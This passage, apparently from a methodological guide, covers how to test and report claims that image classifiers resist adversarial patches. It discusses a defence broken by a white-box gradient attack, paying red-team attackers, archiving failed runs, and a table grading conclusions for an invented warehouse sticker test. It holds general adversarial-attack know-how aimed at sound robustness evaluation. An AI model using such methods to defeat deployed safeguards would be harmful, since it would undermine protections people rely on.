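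A failed attack is also weaker evidence of robustness when the attacker had no access to the model. In the 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the best defence correctly labelled 95% of all the submitted adversarial images. The organisers took this as a sign that reasonable robustness might be possible against attackers who cannot see the model. The winner was the noise-removing network described earlier, whose accuracy later fell to 0% under a white-box attack. That single attack, which had access to the gradients, was much better evidence of whether the network could be broken than a contest with about a hundred teams.

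A reward doesn't guarantee effort, either. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which is about AI safeguards, warns that hired attackers may get bored and stop looking for new methods. It combines contractors with a public bounty, partly so that attackers explore a wider range of strategies. A patch experiment could likewise pay contractors a fee plus a bonus for success, and offer a prize to everyone else. The organisers could score all the designs in simulation and print the best few from each attacker. They should also report how many people took part and how much computation they used, because an unclaimed prize isn't evidence of a barrier if nobody seriously tried to win it.

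### Publishing patterns, logs and failed runs

Other researchers can check a null result only if they can repeat the attack. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences with public code for *AutoAdvExBench* but could reproduce only 46. Most failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, and they stress that the failures don't show the papers were wrong. In 2018, only four of the defences examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had complete public code.

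The decal team set a better example by archiving every optimised patch with its settings and loss history, the result for each image, and the photographs from the physical session. It also documented four software faults that had each produced a plausible but wrong value without an error message. One program used an assumed field of view when it failed to read the camera's data. Another reported the decal's size from a settings file rather than from the decal itself. An outsider could not have found such faults from the success rates alone.

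For a printed patch, a complete record includes the print files, a scan of each print, the printer and paper, and every photograph, including those the team excluded. It also includes failed runs, which readers need to plot the effort curve but physical studies often omit. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises the field for presenting isolated successes that hide the patches' limits.

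### Wording the conclusion

The table lists four conclusions from weakest to strongest, worded for the invented warehouse test. Each requires its own evidence and the evidence for all those above it. The last is an exception, because a certificate or exhaustive search can support it without any failed attack.

| Conclusion | Model wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | "The original sticker caused no more errors than a scrambled one. Its success rate was 3% in 120 photographs from 30 poses." | A good clean baseline, a positive control, a size-matched control and an interval that allows for repeated poses |
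| Not found | "A white-box search at 100 times the original effort found no printed sticker up to 15 centimetres wide that worked in half of the views." | Success on a reference model, checks on the optimiser, an effort curve and a second search method |
| Probably absent | "A working sticker of this size probably does not exist. The same search found 15 of 20 planted weaknesses, and independent attackers also failed." | Known-solution tests, a plan registered in advance, and independent attackers with access and a reward |
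| Excluded within these limits | "With 95% confidence, no upright square sticker up to 8 centimetres wide can cause errors in half of the stated views, provided it changes only the pixels it covers." | A certificate or an exhaustive search, enough independent views, and checks that the camera meets the assumptions |

In the invented case, the team never brought in independent attackers, so it could use the first, second and fourth wordings but not the third.
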